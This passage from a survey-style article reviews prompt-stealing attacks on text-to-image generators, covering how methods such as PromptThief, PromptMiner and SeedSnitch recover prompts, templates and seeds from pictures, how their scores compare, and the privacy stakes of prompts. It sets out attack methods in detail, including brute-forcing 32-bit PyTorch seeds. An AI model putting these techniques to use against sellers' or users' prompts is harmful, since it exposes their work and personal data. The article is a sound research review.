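| PromptStealer | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 4.45 |

Semantic similarity is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the original and recovered prompts. Modifier overlap is the number of modifiers that both prompts contain, divided by the number that appear in either. If each prompt has ten modifiers and they share six, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. PromptStealer's average of 0.43 therefore means that it gets roughly six in ten modifiers word for word, if the two lists are about equally long. "Digital art" does not count as a match for "digital painting". For the human rating, two people compared the pictures for only ten target images.

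The classifier accounts for most of the gain. With an ordinary BLIP caption as the subject, PromptStealer still reached a semantic similarity of 0.66, although the human rating fell to 3.55. A classifier limited to the 1,109 most common modifiers reached 0.67, nearly as well as with a longer list.

The Lexica scores are probably somewhat inflated. The collection contains many groups of similar prompts, often one person's successive attempts at the same picture. If such attempts were split between the training and test sets, the classifier was tested on prompts very similar to ones it had trained on. On 1,000 images from DiffusionDB, the overlap fell to 0.30 and the semantic similarity to 0.64. On ten prompts from marketplaces, the overlap was 0.22. The classifier's performance also depends on the generator whose images it was trained on. Its overlap was 0.45 on pictures from Stable Diffusion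 1.5 but 0.32 on pictures from version 2.0. In a few trials with Midjourney and DALL·E 2, it identified general modifiers such as "octane render" but not the artists.

PromptStealer's worst mistakes are in the subject. It wrote "a young man" where the prompt named the comics character Jughead Jones, and it misidentified a Havanese dog as a Maltese terrier. Anyone who recognises the character or the breed can correct the prompt by hand, so the attack is stronger in practice than its automatic scores indicate.

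### New phrases for each picture

A classifier cannot output a phrase that is missing from its list. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed list covered 77.8 per cent of the modifiers they were looking for. Their method, Prometheus, also collects phrases from descriptions of the target image, which raised coverage to 95.8 per cent. Prometheus needs no training, but it needs a proxy model, an open image generator that runs on the attacker's own computer and stands in for the real one.

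Prometheus first uses BLIP to generate up to 400 different captions of the image, because a single caption often misses the important detail. For a picture of the superhero Black Panther, BLIP's basic caption mentioned only a hero in a black costume, which a generator could easily draw as Batman. The phrase "Black Panther" came from the extra captions. A grammar parser then extracts noun phrases and prepositional phrases, such as "during a sunset", from the captions.

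The program then ranks the new phrases and those from the fixed list. CLIP Interrogator ranks a phrase by its own similarity to the image, while Prometheus measures how much the phrase improves the prompt p it joins:

score(m) = S(f(p + m), g(x)) - S(f(p), g(x)),

with f, g and S as in the PEZ loss. For example, suppose the caption "a castle on a hill" has a similarity of 0.26 to a watercolour of a castle. By itself, "medieval fortress" scores 0.24 and "watercolour" 0.20, so CLIP Interrogator ranks the fortress higher. But the caption already covers the castle. If adding "medieval fortress" raises the similarity only to 0.262 and adding "watercolour" raises it to 0.30, Prometheus puts "watercolour" first. Zhao and colleagues found that similarity measured in context had a correlation of 0.65 with closeness to the original prompt, compared with 0.37 for the usual measure.

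Finally, Prometheus tests the phrases on the proxy model. It adds one phrase, generates a picture and keeps the phrase if the new picture is closer to the target by more than a small threshold. It measures closeness by combining CLIP image similarity with LPIPS. Zhao and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on visual likeness, because some of the target's details come from random noise and the search would start adding phrases to match them. With 200 trial pictures, the whole process takes about two minutes.

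For a sculpture-like picture of two Mickey Mice talking in a concert hall, Prometheus returned a prompt containing "auditorium", "orchestra" and "hyper realism". PromptStealer placed Mickey in a movie theater and added its usual "artstation" and "8k". OpenAI's GPT-4o described the characters as mouse-like cartoon figures without naming them.

The new steps each improve the results modestly. On 24 prompts from marketplaces, the similarity between the recovered and original prompts was 0.814 with the phrases from the captions and 0.796 without them, as measured by Sentence-BERT, a language model that compares the meanings of sentences. Replacing the contextual ranking with the usual one lowered the similarity by 0.025 with one proxy model and by less than 0.01 with the other two. Because the search adds one phrase at a time, it can miss two phrases that help only together, like "hot" and "dog".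 Zhao and colleagues estimate that testing pairs would take about 100 times as long.

### Learning from trial pictures

*PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind EDITOR, describes a method that is also meant to avoid phrase lists and training prompts. The method, PromptMiner, needs the target image and a generator it can query. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. Each action is the choice of the next token, and the reward is the CLIP similarity between the target and the picture generated from the finished prompt. PromptMiner adjusts only a small network added inside a captioning model, after first training that network to imitate the captioner's own sentences.

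The difficulty is that the reward comes only at the end, so the program gets little information about which words were good. Li and colleagues therefore give a small reward after every token. Let Φ be CLIP's similarity between the unfinished prompt and the target image, and Ψ the similarity of the finished picture to the target. Leaving out a discount factor and a scaling constant, the rewards are

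- Φ(next) - Φ(current) after each token,
- Ψ - Φ(current) when the prompt ends.

Suppose the prompt grows from "a" to "a red" to "a red fox", Φ rises from 0.10 to 0.18 to 0.30, and the final picture scores 0.85. The rewards are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.55, which sum to 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. The intermediate values always cancel, so the total depends only on the starting point and the final picture. The extra rewards speed up learning without changing which prompt is best.

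This phase mostly finds the subject, because captioning models have learned few modifiers. PromptMiner adds the modifiers by fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps the interesting ones to alter again. PromptMiner keeps a small pool of the best prompts, picks one and has a vision-language model change it, for example by adding a colour, a lighting effect or an artistic medium. It then generates a picture from the new prompt and adds the prompt to the pool if the score is high enough. Li and colleagues found that about 100 trial pictures in each phase were enough.

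PromptMiner improved image similarity much more than text similarity. On Lexica prompts with the generator SDXL-Turbo, its image similarity was 0.911, against 0.856 for CLIP Interrogator, but both had a text similarity of 0.591. Mallick and colleagues object that PromptMiner optimises the same measure that its evaluation uses, and that the same generator makes both the targets and the reconstructions. Li and colleagues did test 50 images from unknown generators, and PromptMiner still led on image similarity. This answers the objection about the generator, but PromptMiner was still optimised for the measure used to score it.

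PromptThief generates fewer trial pictures because it learns from known prompts first. Deng, Li and colleagues, in *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, argue that captioners and classifiers lose information because they never check what a phrase does in the generator. They also observe that phrases differ greatly in how much they affect the picture. PromptThief has three parts:

1. **Fine-tuning.** A vision-language model learns to write the original prompts of Lexica images.
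2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes several prompts for each image, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Half of the score is semantic similarity to the original prompt and half is word overlap. No pictures are necessary, because the training data include the original prompts.
3. **Search.** For a new target image, the model writes ten prompts, which supply a pool of subjects and a pool of modifiers. PromptThief generates a picture for each subject and keeps the one whose style is closest to the target. It accepts any modifier that appears in more than half of the ten prompts. It tries the others one by one, most frequent first, and keeps those that bring the style closer, until the prompt reaches 77 tokens.

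The search usually takes 30 to 67 pictures. Deng and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on Lexica images:

| Parts in use | Semantic similarity of prompts | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Search only | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.89 |

PromptStealer's prompts also reached a semantic similarity of 0.69 in Deng and colleagues' tests, so PromptThief's advantage is again in the pictures generated from its prompts. PromptThief also needs the right generator for its search. Semantic similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.59 when the search used Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a DALL·E picture, or the reverse. PromptThief is weakest on realistic photographs, where it tends to reduce a detailed description of the light to "cinematic lighting" and in one case left out the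 bookshelf in the background.

### Recovering the seed first

Prometheus, PromptMiner and PromptThief all compare a trial image with a target generated from different noise. Mächtle and colleagues found that the usual distance measures change more when the seed changes than when the prompt's modifiers do. A good prompt can therefore score worse than a bad one because of the noise. An attacker who knows the seed can avoid this problem.

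Many image generation programs use the PyTorch library, whose standard random number generator for the CPU uses only the lowest 32 bits of the seed. Seeds 7 and 4,294,967,303, for example, produce identical noise because they differ by exactly 2³². The generator therefore has only about 4.3 billion distinct seeds. The reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 chooses from only 100,000 seeds.

Mächtle and colleagues wrote a program, SeedSnitch, that tries every possible seed. It found the seeds for about 95 per cent of the images tested from CivitAI, a site where people share generated pictures, and took 140 minutes per image. That works out to about half a million seeds per second, far too fast to generate a picture for each, so the program presumably looks for traces of the noise in the finished image.

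A second program, PromptPirate, then searches for the prompt with a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like PromptEvolver's, and generates every trial picture from the recovered seed. Because the noise and other settings are the same, any remaining difference from the target comes from the prompt. PromptPirate's pictures were 8 to 11 per cent closer to the targets in LPIPS than those of PromptStealer, PH2P and CLIP Interrogator. The prompts may not be better by the same amount, because the right noise alone brings a picture closer, as in the tests of Dualin.

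The attack requires the exact model, its settings and its way of producing noise. A few models dominate sharing sites, so the model is often easy to guess. The flaw affects several popular programs, including ComfyUI and InvokeAI. It affects AUTOMATIC1111, another widely used program, only on macOS, and Hugging Face's Diffusers library only in some configurations. The attack does not work on a commercial service that does not reveal how it makes its noise.

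### Checking claims about the picture

PROVE, which Mallick and colleagues released in August 2026, uses neither training nor trial pictures. It describes the image in detail and checks the description piece by piece:

1. A vision-language model writes a caption and lists every object it sees. An object detector then marks the region of each object in the image.
2. The vision-language model describes each region separately, and a program splits the descriptions into single claims, such as "brown dog" or "red collar". CLIP checks each claim against its region.
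3. The program works out the number of objects and their positions directly from the detected regions.
4. Fixed rules join the caption, the surviving claims, the counts and the positions into a prompt.

The check compares a claim with the plain name of the object. PROVE keeps a claim c about a region x with label l if

S(f(c), g(x)) - S(f(l), g(x)) ≥ -δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. (The program first attaches the label to the claim, so that "red collar" becomes a text about a dog.) Suppose "dog" scores 0.26 on a region and δ is 0.02. A claim about a red collar that scores 0.25 stays, and a claim about a hat that scores 0.21 goes. PROVE needs the tolerance because of CLIP's bias against detailed texts, and it exempts counts and positions from the check because CLIP judges them poorly. An object that neither the caption nor the list mentions can never enter the prompt.

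PROVE is best suited to crowded scenes, where counts and positions matter. On ordinary photographs its reconstructions beat those of all seven methods in the comparison, but photographs have no original prompt to recover. On Lexica images, the similarity between PROVE's prompts and the originals was 0.470 with the generator FLUX.1, against 0.466 for a vision-language model that simply described the picture. PROVE is also designed not to name artists or websites, so it cannot recover those modifiers, which make up about a fifth of the modifiers in an average prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection.

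### Templates from several pictures

Sellers on prompt marketplaces often offer a template, which is a prompt with a gap for the subject, and display several pictures made from it. A method that works on one picture at a time tends to copy details specific to that picture. *Vulnerability of Text-to-Image Models to Prompt Template Stealing* (Wu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a golden sun that appears in only one of four sample pictures and is therefore not part of the template.

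PromptStealer can make some use of several images generated from the same prompt. When Shen and colleagues chose the best subject from these images and combined all the modifiers, the semantic similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.77. Prometheus uses a language model to merge the prompts from each image into one.

Wu and colleagues designed their own method, EvoStealer, for templates from the start. It adapts differential evolution, a search method for lists of numbers. From three candidates x₁, x₂ and x₃, differential evolution makes a new one,

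β = x₁ + F(x₂ - x₃),

where F sets the size of the change, and then mixes β with a fourth candidate. With x₁ = (1, 2), x₂ = (3, 1), x₃ = (2, 1) and F = 0.5, the result is (1.5, 2). When x₂ and x₃ agree on a number, that number in x₁ stays the same.

EvoStealer does the same with words. A vision-language model describes each sample picture in a fixed format with a subject, four kinds of modifiers and a supplement for anything else. To combine descriptions, the model finds the modifiers that differ between two of them, changes these using one of the sample pictures as a reference, and adds the result to another description. When it mixes this with a further candidate, it keeps what the two share and varies only the rest, so features common to all the pictures tend to survive. Candidates continue to the next round based on a score that uses the sample pictures and one newly generated picture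 per candidate, so five candidates over five rounds require 25 generated pictures.

Wu and colleagues tested EvoStealer on PRISM, a collection of 50 free templates with nine DALL·E 3 pictures each. EvoStealer was given five of the nine pictures, and the other four, which showed new subjects, tested whether the recovered template worked for them too. On the harder templates, its average score across several measures of image and text similarity was 75.2 for the subjects it had been given and 74.2 for the new ones. CLIP Interrogator's score fell from 68.5 to 63.5.

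Zou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models*, introduced RLStealer, which replaces the evolutionary search with a small network that learns which of four ways of combining descriptions to apply next. After training, RLStealer can steal a template without generating any pictures. Its scores are within about one point of EvoStealer's, but this difference should be treated with caution because Zou trained on 20 of the 50 PRISM templates without reporting their scores separately, and DALL·E 3 pictures were too expensive for repeated runs. Choosing the combinations at random and keeping the best result scored only about two points lower on the easy templates and half a point lower on the hard ones, so most of the performance comes from GPT-4o's descriptions and the ways of combining them, and little comes from the learned strategy.

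### Prompts behind text and video

The same kind of attack works on outputs other than images. Mallick and colleagues credit *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) with extending prompt stealing across text and image generators. Deng and colleagues describe what is very probably the same method under the name DI-FT and also list text-to-video generators among its targets. DI-FT trains a model to write the prompt behind an output and rewards it by BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the word sequences two texts share.

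BLEU compares only the prompts, so it can be used whether they produced an essay or a picture. For pictures this is also a weakness, because BLEU gives the same credit for matching a word that hardly affects the image as for matching one that sets its whole style. In Deng and colleagues' tests, DI-FT's prompts were closer to the originals than CLIP Interrogator's (0.54 against 0.50), but the pictures they produced were slightly further from the targets.

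## How much of the original prompt is recovered

Text and picture scores often don't match, as with DI-FT, so any figure for how much of a prompt an attack recovers depends on what the researchers compared. In the published tests, no method regularly recovers the original wording. The better ones recover the general subject and some of the modifiers, and on several measures an ordinary captioner does about as well as many specialised attacks.

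### What each measure tests

| Measure | What it compares | Aim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Recovered prompt and original prompt | Learning what someone typed |
| Image similarity | Target and a picture from the recovered prompt | Remaking the image |
| Style similarity | The same two pictures, mainly by colour, texture and artistic style | Reusing a style, if tested with a new subject |
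| Image-text similarity | Recovered prompt and a picture | None directly |
| Prompt significance | Text similarity multiplied by rescaled image similarity | A mixture of the first two |

Researchers usually compute text similarity with CLIP's text encoder or Sentence-BERT. Text similarity comes closer than the other measures to showing what a person typed, but it is coarse. Two long prompts can have a high similarity score even if only one contains a person's name.

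Image similarity matters most to someone who wants to copy the picture. Mächtle and colleagues, for example, define the attacker's goal as reproducing the image's style, composition and main features. Deng and colleagues measure style with CSD (Contrastive Style Descriptors), an image encoder that responds less to content than CLIP does. To test whether a recovered prompt can be reused, they replace its subject with "young wife", "young husband" or "elderly man" and measure the style again.

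They also propose prompt significance, which they define as

PS = T × (I - B)/(C - B).

T is the text similarity and I the image similarity. B is the target's average similarity to pictures from 100 unrelated prompts, and C is its similarity to a new picture from the original prompt. Rescaling I between B and C helps because unrelated pictures already score well above 0, and even the original prompt does not reproduce the target exactly from a different seed. Suppose B is 0.5, C is 0.9, and an attack reaches I = 0.74 and T = 0.5. The fraction (I − B)/(C − B) is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, so PS is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An attack with T = 0.6 and a fraction of 0.5 gets the same score, so you can't tell from PS alone whether an attack did better on the wording or the picture. *VI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering the prompts behind generated videos, has a similar combined score that averages a prompt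 score and a video score, but it also defines each part separately.

PEZ optimises image-text similarity between the recovered prompt and the target image. On Lexica, Deng and colleagues found that image-text similarity had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with text similarity and image similarity. But they measured it between the recovered prompt and the picture generated from that prompt, so a prompt for a dog that produces a dog scores well even if the target shows a cat. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the version that PEZ uses.

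Researchers still report that version as a sign of a good prompt. Liu and colleagues, for example, list Dualin's scores on it under prompt alignment. They also had Google's Gemini 3.0 rate how well each prompt fits the target, and Dualin scored 8.7 and Visually Guided Decoding 8.1, but neither test involves an original prompt.

### Optimisers against captioners

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) ran the first head-to-head test of prompt optimisers on images in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. They took 100 prompts from DiffusionDB and generated ten pictures from each with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then recovered a prompt from every picture with each method, and generated two new pictures from each recovered prompt. Besides PEZ, they tested these methods:

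- **Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG)** comes from research on getting chatbots to break their safety rules. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps of a single token, computes the actual loss for a random batch of them, and keeps the best.
- **Random search** also swaps one token at a time, but picks its candidates without a gradient.
- **AutoDAN** builds the prompt from left to right, one token at a time. An optional term, the language prior, favours words that a language model considers likely to come next.
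- **PRISM** uses a vision-language model to write a prompt, generates a picture from it, and has the model revise the prompt after comparing the picture with the target. (Wu and colleagues' template collection has the same name but is unrelated.)
- **BLIP-2** writes one caption and does no search.

Every optimiser reached a higher CLIP similarity to the target than PRISM, BLIP-2 or the original prompts. A search for the highest CLIP score can therefore end at a text other than the original prompt.

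| Method | Similarity to the original prompt | KID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.440 | 0.0385 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.397 | 0.0489 |
| AutoDAN with language prior | 0.355 | not given |
| PEZ | 0.346 | 0.0482 |

KID compares two sets of pictures by the statistics of their features, and is about 0 when the same prompt produced both sets. BLIP-2 and PEZ have nearly equal KID scores. BLIP-2 does better on FID, a related measure (270 against 280, where lower is better), and its advantage is clearer when the text of the prompts is compared. Three of the four researchers had also helped to develop PRISM, so the result for BLIP-2 is better evidence than the result for PRISM that optimising for CLIP is a poor way to find the original prompt.

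GCG and random search performed almost identically, and both came close to their best prompts within about 25 of 3,000 steps. This suggests that GCG's gradient contributed little. PEZ improved more slowly but ended ahead of both on text and image similarity. Earlier research on chatbots, by contrast, found that GCG works and PEZ doesn't. Williams and colleagues don't establish why the results differ.

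### Specialised attacks against general captioners

In *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, Deng and colleagues tested older attacks on 1,000 random prompt-image pairs from Lexica. On image and style similarity, PromptStealer and DI-FT were not significantly better than BLIP, CLIP Interrogator and GPT-4o, none of which was trained to steal prompts. The two attacks did better on text similarity. The researchers conclude that most of the extra words these attacks recover hardly affect the image.

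Their table of scores for Lexica pictures and Stable Diffusion 1.4 also includes their own attack, PromptThief, and Textual Inversion, which learns a new vector for an image instead of finding words.

| Method | Text | Image | Style | Prompt significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
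| PEZ | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| PH2P | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| DI-FT | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| PromptStealer | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| PromptThief | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

PromptStealer also does badly when the subject changes. Its style similarity falls from 0.46 to between 0.22 and 0.27, while GPT-4o's falls only from 0.44 to between 0.38 and 0.40. PromptThief keeps between 0.51 and 0.53. A plain description from GPT-4o therefore works better than PromptStealer for reusing a style, even though PromptStealer recovers far more of the original text.

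Deng and colleagues attribute the white-box failures to a gap between two stages, saying that PEZ and PH2P find a good vector and then lose meaning by rounding it to tokens. This doesn't describe either method well, since both compute gradients at real tokens to reduce that loss, and PEZ never runs the generator. The finding that CLIP scores other texts higher than the original prompt explains PEZ's text score more simply.

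Their explanation for the older black-box methods, which never test a phrase in the generator, is more convincing. A captioner also loses detail both when it compresses the image into an embedding and when it writes text from that embedding. PromptThief scores higher than PromptStealer on prompt significance (0.53 against 0.37), but the two tie on text similarity, so the lead must come from the images. Deng and colleagues instead suggest that PromptThief's wording is much closer to the original.

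PromptThief's scores should also be discounted somewhat, because the evaluation uses the same text and style similarity measures that guide its training and search. Image similarity is a fairer test because PromptThief does not optimise it directly, and on that measure it leads CLIP Interrogator by 0.12. PromptThief also led on marketplace prompts, with a text similarity of 0.71 for DALL·E 3 pictures against 0.63 for PromptStealer, but that test used only ten prompts.

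### Plain descriptions on newer generators

Mallick and colleagues compared PROVE with seven other methods on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, using 100 images from each of three collections. Their main image measure, DINO, uses a network trained on images without captions. None of the methods optimises DINO, so it is a more independent measure than CLIP. Each cell in the table below gives the FLUX.1 score first and the Stable Diffusion 3.5 score second.

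| Method | DINO, MS COCO | DINO, Lexica | Text similarity, Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.426 / 0.480 | 0.535 / 0.480 | 0.288 / 0.306 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.520 / 0.505 | 0.607 / 0.587 | 0.328 / 0.351 |
| Vision-language model | 0.578 / 0.597 | 0.621 / 0.627 | 0.466 / 0.474 |
| PH2P | 0.033 / 0.024 | 0.137 / 0.101 | 0.154 / 0.154 |
| STEPS | 0.359 / 0.419 | 0.540 / 0.515 | 0.372 / 0.392 |
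| Visually Guided Decoding | 0.357 / 0.402 | 0.468 / 0.420 | 0.405 / 0.411 |
| PromptMiner | 0.518 / 0.533 | 0.742 / 0.596 | 0.467 / 0.481 |
| PROVE | 0.660 / 0.615 | 0.741 / 0.611 | 0.470 / 0.493 |

PROVE's lead on photographs does not fully carry over to Lexica, the only one of the three collections with original prompts. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the vision-language model's plain description of the image beat PROVE on DINO and LPIPS, and CLIP Interrogator beat it on the CLIP score. Even with Stable Diffusion 3.5, PROVE's text similarity is only 0.019 higher than the plain description's, a small difference for 100 images.

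The paper defines its CLIP score as the similarity between the recovered prompt and the target image. But some values reach 0.89, while the best text-image similarity for Dualin on DiffusionDB was 0.353, so the scores are probably similarities between two images.

Mallick and colleagues object that PromptMiner adapts to a single generator, and a cross-test supports this. When one of two generators made the target image and the other made the reconstruction, PromptMiner's DINO scores were 0.593 and 0.615, compared with 0.645 and 0.641 for PROVE. When FLUX.1 made both images, PromptMiner matched PROVE on Lexica. Mallick and colleagues also criticize PromptMiner for circularity, but PROVE is not entirely free of it, since it filters its claims with CLIP and then reports a CLIP score.

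Human ratings avoid this kind of circularity if the raters don't know which method made which picture. Li and colleagues hid the methods and prompts from their raters and shuffled the pictures. Zhao and colleagues collected 103 valid questionnaires in which people compared pairs of pictures without knowing the purpose of the study, and Prometheus received the highest ratings. Such ratings measure how well a prompt remakes an image, but not how close the prompt is to the original text.

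### Why one method gets different scores

The same method can look strong in one paper and nearly useless in another. The table gives the text similarity between recovered and original prompts in four papers.

| Paper | Original prompts | Text model | BLIP | CLIP Interrogator | PromptStealer | PH2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Lexica | CLIP | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.70 | not tested |
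| Deng and colleagues | Lexica | CLIP | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Mallick and colleagues | Lexica | Sentence-BERT | 0.29 | 0.33 | not tested | 0.15 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Marketplaces | Sentence-BERT | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The first two papers report similar results because they used the same collection and the same kind of text model. Zhao and colleagues used marketplace prompts, and their scores span a much narrower range. Even PH2P's strings of unrelated words reach 0.62 in their test, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that an attack recovered 80 per cent of the prompt. Sentence-BERT is also a family of models, and the two papers that used it may have used different ones, which would explain part of the gap between them.

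A success threshold can exaggerate small differences. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful if its text similarity exceeds 0.8. CLIP Interrogator's average similarity was 0.779 in their test with new subjects and 0.805 when they merged its prompts from several pictures. The average rose by only 0.026, but the success rate rose from 22.9 to 72.9 per cent. Prometheus's advantage of 25 percentage points over PromptStealer with Stable Diffusion 3.5 (62.5 against 37.5 per cent) depends on the same threshold, and on only 24 pairs of prompts and pictures.

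The choice of image generator affects results most for methods that produce odd tokens. PH2P's image similarity on MS COCO was 0.77 in its own paper, but Mallick and colleagues reported a corresponding figure of 0.41 using FLUX.1, which has an additional T5 text encoder.

Deng and colleagues state that PromptStealer recovers only 9.88 per cent of modifiers, but Shen and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.43 on Lexica. These figures must come from different tests or different ways of counting, because the share of original modifiers recovered can never be lower than the overlap, which also penalizes wrong additions.

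### Which words leave no trace

One prompt that Williams and colleagues used describes a friendly goblin covered in "branches and moss", lists its facial features, and ends with the names of three artists. The table shows what four of the methods recovered from the resulting picture.

| Original prompt | PRISM | BLIP-2 | PEZ | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goblin | "goblin" | "troll" | "orc", "loki" | nothing direct |
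| friendly | "friendly", "smiling" | "smiley face" | "smiling", "goofy" | nothing |
| big human nose, wide eyes, dark hair | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| big ears | nothing | nothing | nothing | "ears" |
| branches and moss | "tangled branches" | "leaves and branches" | "tree", "arbor" | "trees" |
| three artists' names | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Some of these gaps are failures of the methods, since a nose and wide eyes can be visible in a picture and a longer description would probably mention them. The artists' names may have changed the brushwork or the colours, but other names, or a phrase such as "fantasy painting", could have had a similar effect, so the picture may not show which names were used. No one could tell from the picture that the prompt apparently misspells one artist's name, Daniel Dociu, as "docciu", or that it puts double brackets around "human",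 which in some Stable Diffusion programs gives a word more weight.

Recovery also adds words that were not in the original prompt. The prompts recovered by PRISM, BLIP-2 and GCG all include "green" or "greener", but the original never mentions the colour. The generator probably made the goblin green because goblins in its training pictures usually are. A reader of the recovered prompt could not tell which details the user asked for and which the generator added.

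Deng and colleagues measure a word's contribution by removing it, generating the picture again and recording how much the quality score drops. They derive an upper limit on this drop from cross-attention. One part of the limit comes from the removed token's own attention weight and value vector, and the other from the change in the remaining weights, which must again sum to 1. Removing a token with weight a at some location multiplies every other weight there by 1/(1 - a), so the others grow by about 2 per cent if a is 0.02 and double if a is 0.5. Removing a word that receives little attention anywhere should therefore have little effect on the picture.

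The proof treats the other tokens' vectors as fixed. But in CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so deleting an early word changes the vectors of all the later ones. A word can therefore influence the picture through later tokens even if the denoiser gives it little direct attention. When the researchers removed phrases from real prompts, a few of the phrases strongly affected text similarity, while many different modifiers affected style similarity.

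### How well people guess

In *Prompt and Circumstances*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2026) report how well 230 people could guess prompts from pictures. Each person saw five pictures generated from PromptHero prompts and five from simpler prompts that combined a common subject, such as a cat or a robot, with one to five modifiers. They had one attempt per picture. Most participants were between 18 and 44, and 16 per cent had a background in the arts.

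To score a guess, the researchers generated 200 pictures from the original prompt and 50 from the guess, then compared the two sets of similarity scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of scores below each value. A guess counted as a hit if the test found no significant difference at the 5 per cent level. If each picture supplies one score, the gap must be below about 0.22. An exact copy of the prompt would count as a hit about 95 per cent of the time.

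| Similarity measure | Simple prompts, hits | PromptHero prompts, hits | Simple prompts, guess merged with CLIP Interrogator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageHash | 53.3% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| LPIPS | 22.9% | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 7.3% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 7.1% | 7.2% | 5.8% |

Trinh and colleagues set ImageHash aside because it reduces a picture to a short code that captures only its rough appearance. About one guess in fourteen passed on the CLIP measures. That rate may be too high, since a test on 50 pictures can miss a real difference, and a larger sample would turn some passes into failures.

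For the last column, GPT-4 combined each guess with CLIP Interrogator's text into at most 25 words. This lowered the hit rate on every measure except ImageHash. The added phrases were probably often wrong, because CLIP Interrogator rarely finds the modifiers that people typed.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that people often recognise the subject but struggle with the modifiers, and that prompts are fairly resistant to guessing. The hit rates support the conclusion that few guesses are good substitutes for the original, but they are based on comparing pictures, not counting correct words. Participants also had only one attempt, which is an unrealistic limit for someone who really wants the prompt. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* (2025), an experiment by largely the same group, 20 people each had ten attempts at remaking each of ten target images. Their pictures came significantly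 closer to the targets, according to both the participants' own judgement and the automatic measures.

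## Prompts as personal data

Recovering the exact words of a prompt matters most when they reveal something about the writer or someone the prompt describes. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A prompt can therefore be personal data without containing a name, if something else links it to its writer.

### What prompt collections contain

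Researchers can study real prompts because many early users generated pictures in public. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million images and 1.8 million different prompts from Stable Diffusion's official Discord server, where users typed prompts to a bot in shared channels. Over 65,000 of the images came from prompts containing "Donald Trump" and over 48,000 from prompts containing "Joe Biden". The names of female celebrities were also common, and some appeared in sexual prompts that the researchers think could count as non-consensual pornography.

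One such prompt is weak evidence about its writer, who may have been joking or testing the program. A series of prompts from one person reveals more. DiffusionDB records the time of each image and replaces the username with a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the name. Wang and colleagues left out the usernames because linking sensitive prompts to their writers could cause harm. But all of one user's prompts still have the same code, so a reader can follow them in order. A reader who suspects a particular user can also hash that username and look for the same code in the dataset. This works unless the researchers mixed a secret value into each name before hashing.

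The order of a user's prompts matters because people revise them. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, found that image prompts are much longer than web searches and that people make more edits within a session. A log can therefore show how a plan develops, for example through successive prompts for the logo of a business that its owner has not announced.

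DiffusionDB probably understates how personal prompts can be. The server's rules forbid personal information in prompts, moderators remove violations, and other users can read the prompts. Its users were also early adopters, probably young and comfortable with technology, as *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) notes. People disclose more in private. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an automatic classifier found explicit personal health information in about 21 per cent of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Some users named a hospital or a doctor, and some mentioned mental illness, sexually transmitted infections or substance use. These were not image prompts, but people now ask the same assistants for pictures.

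### What the picture gives back

Suppose someone types "my sister Anna Keller in a hospital bed after her second round of chemotherapy, watercolour". The generator will probably paint a woman in a hospital bed, and the better recovery methods would return roughly that description, perhaps with the medium. If the woman wears a headscarf, a captioner might mention cancer. The name, the family relationship and the number of treatments are lost, because nothing in the painting distinguishes Anna from other women.

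| Information in the prompt | Recovered from the picture | Recovered from a leaked log |
|---|---|---|
| Visible subject | Usually, in other words | Exact wording |
| Name of a celebrity or well-known character | Sometimes | Exact wording |
| Name of a private person | No, unless it appears as lettering | Exact wording |
| Illness, sexuality or plans | Only what the picture shows | Exact wording |
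| Who typed it, and when | No | Often |

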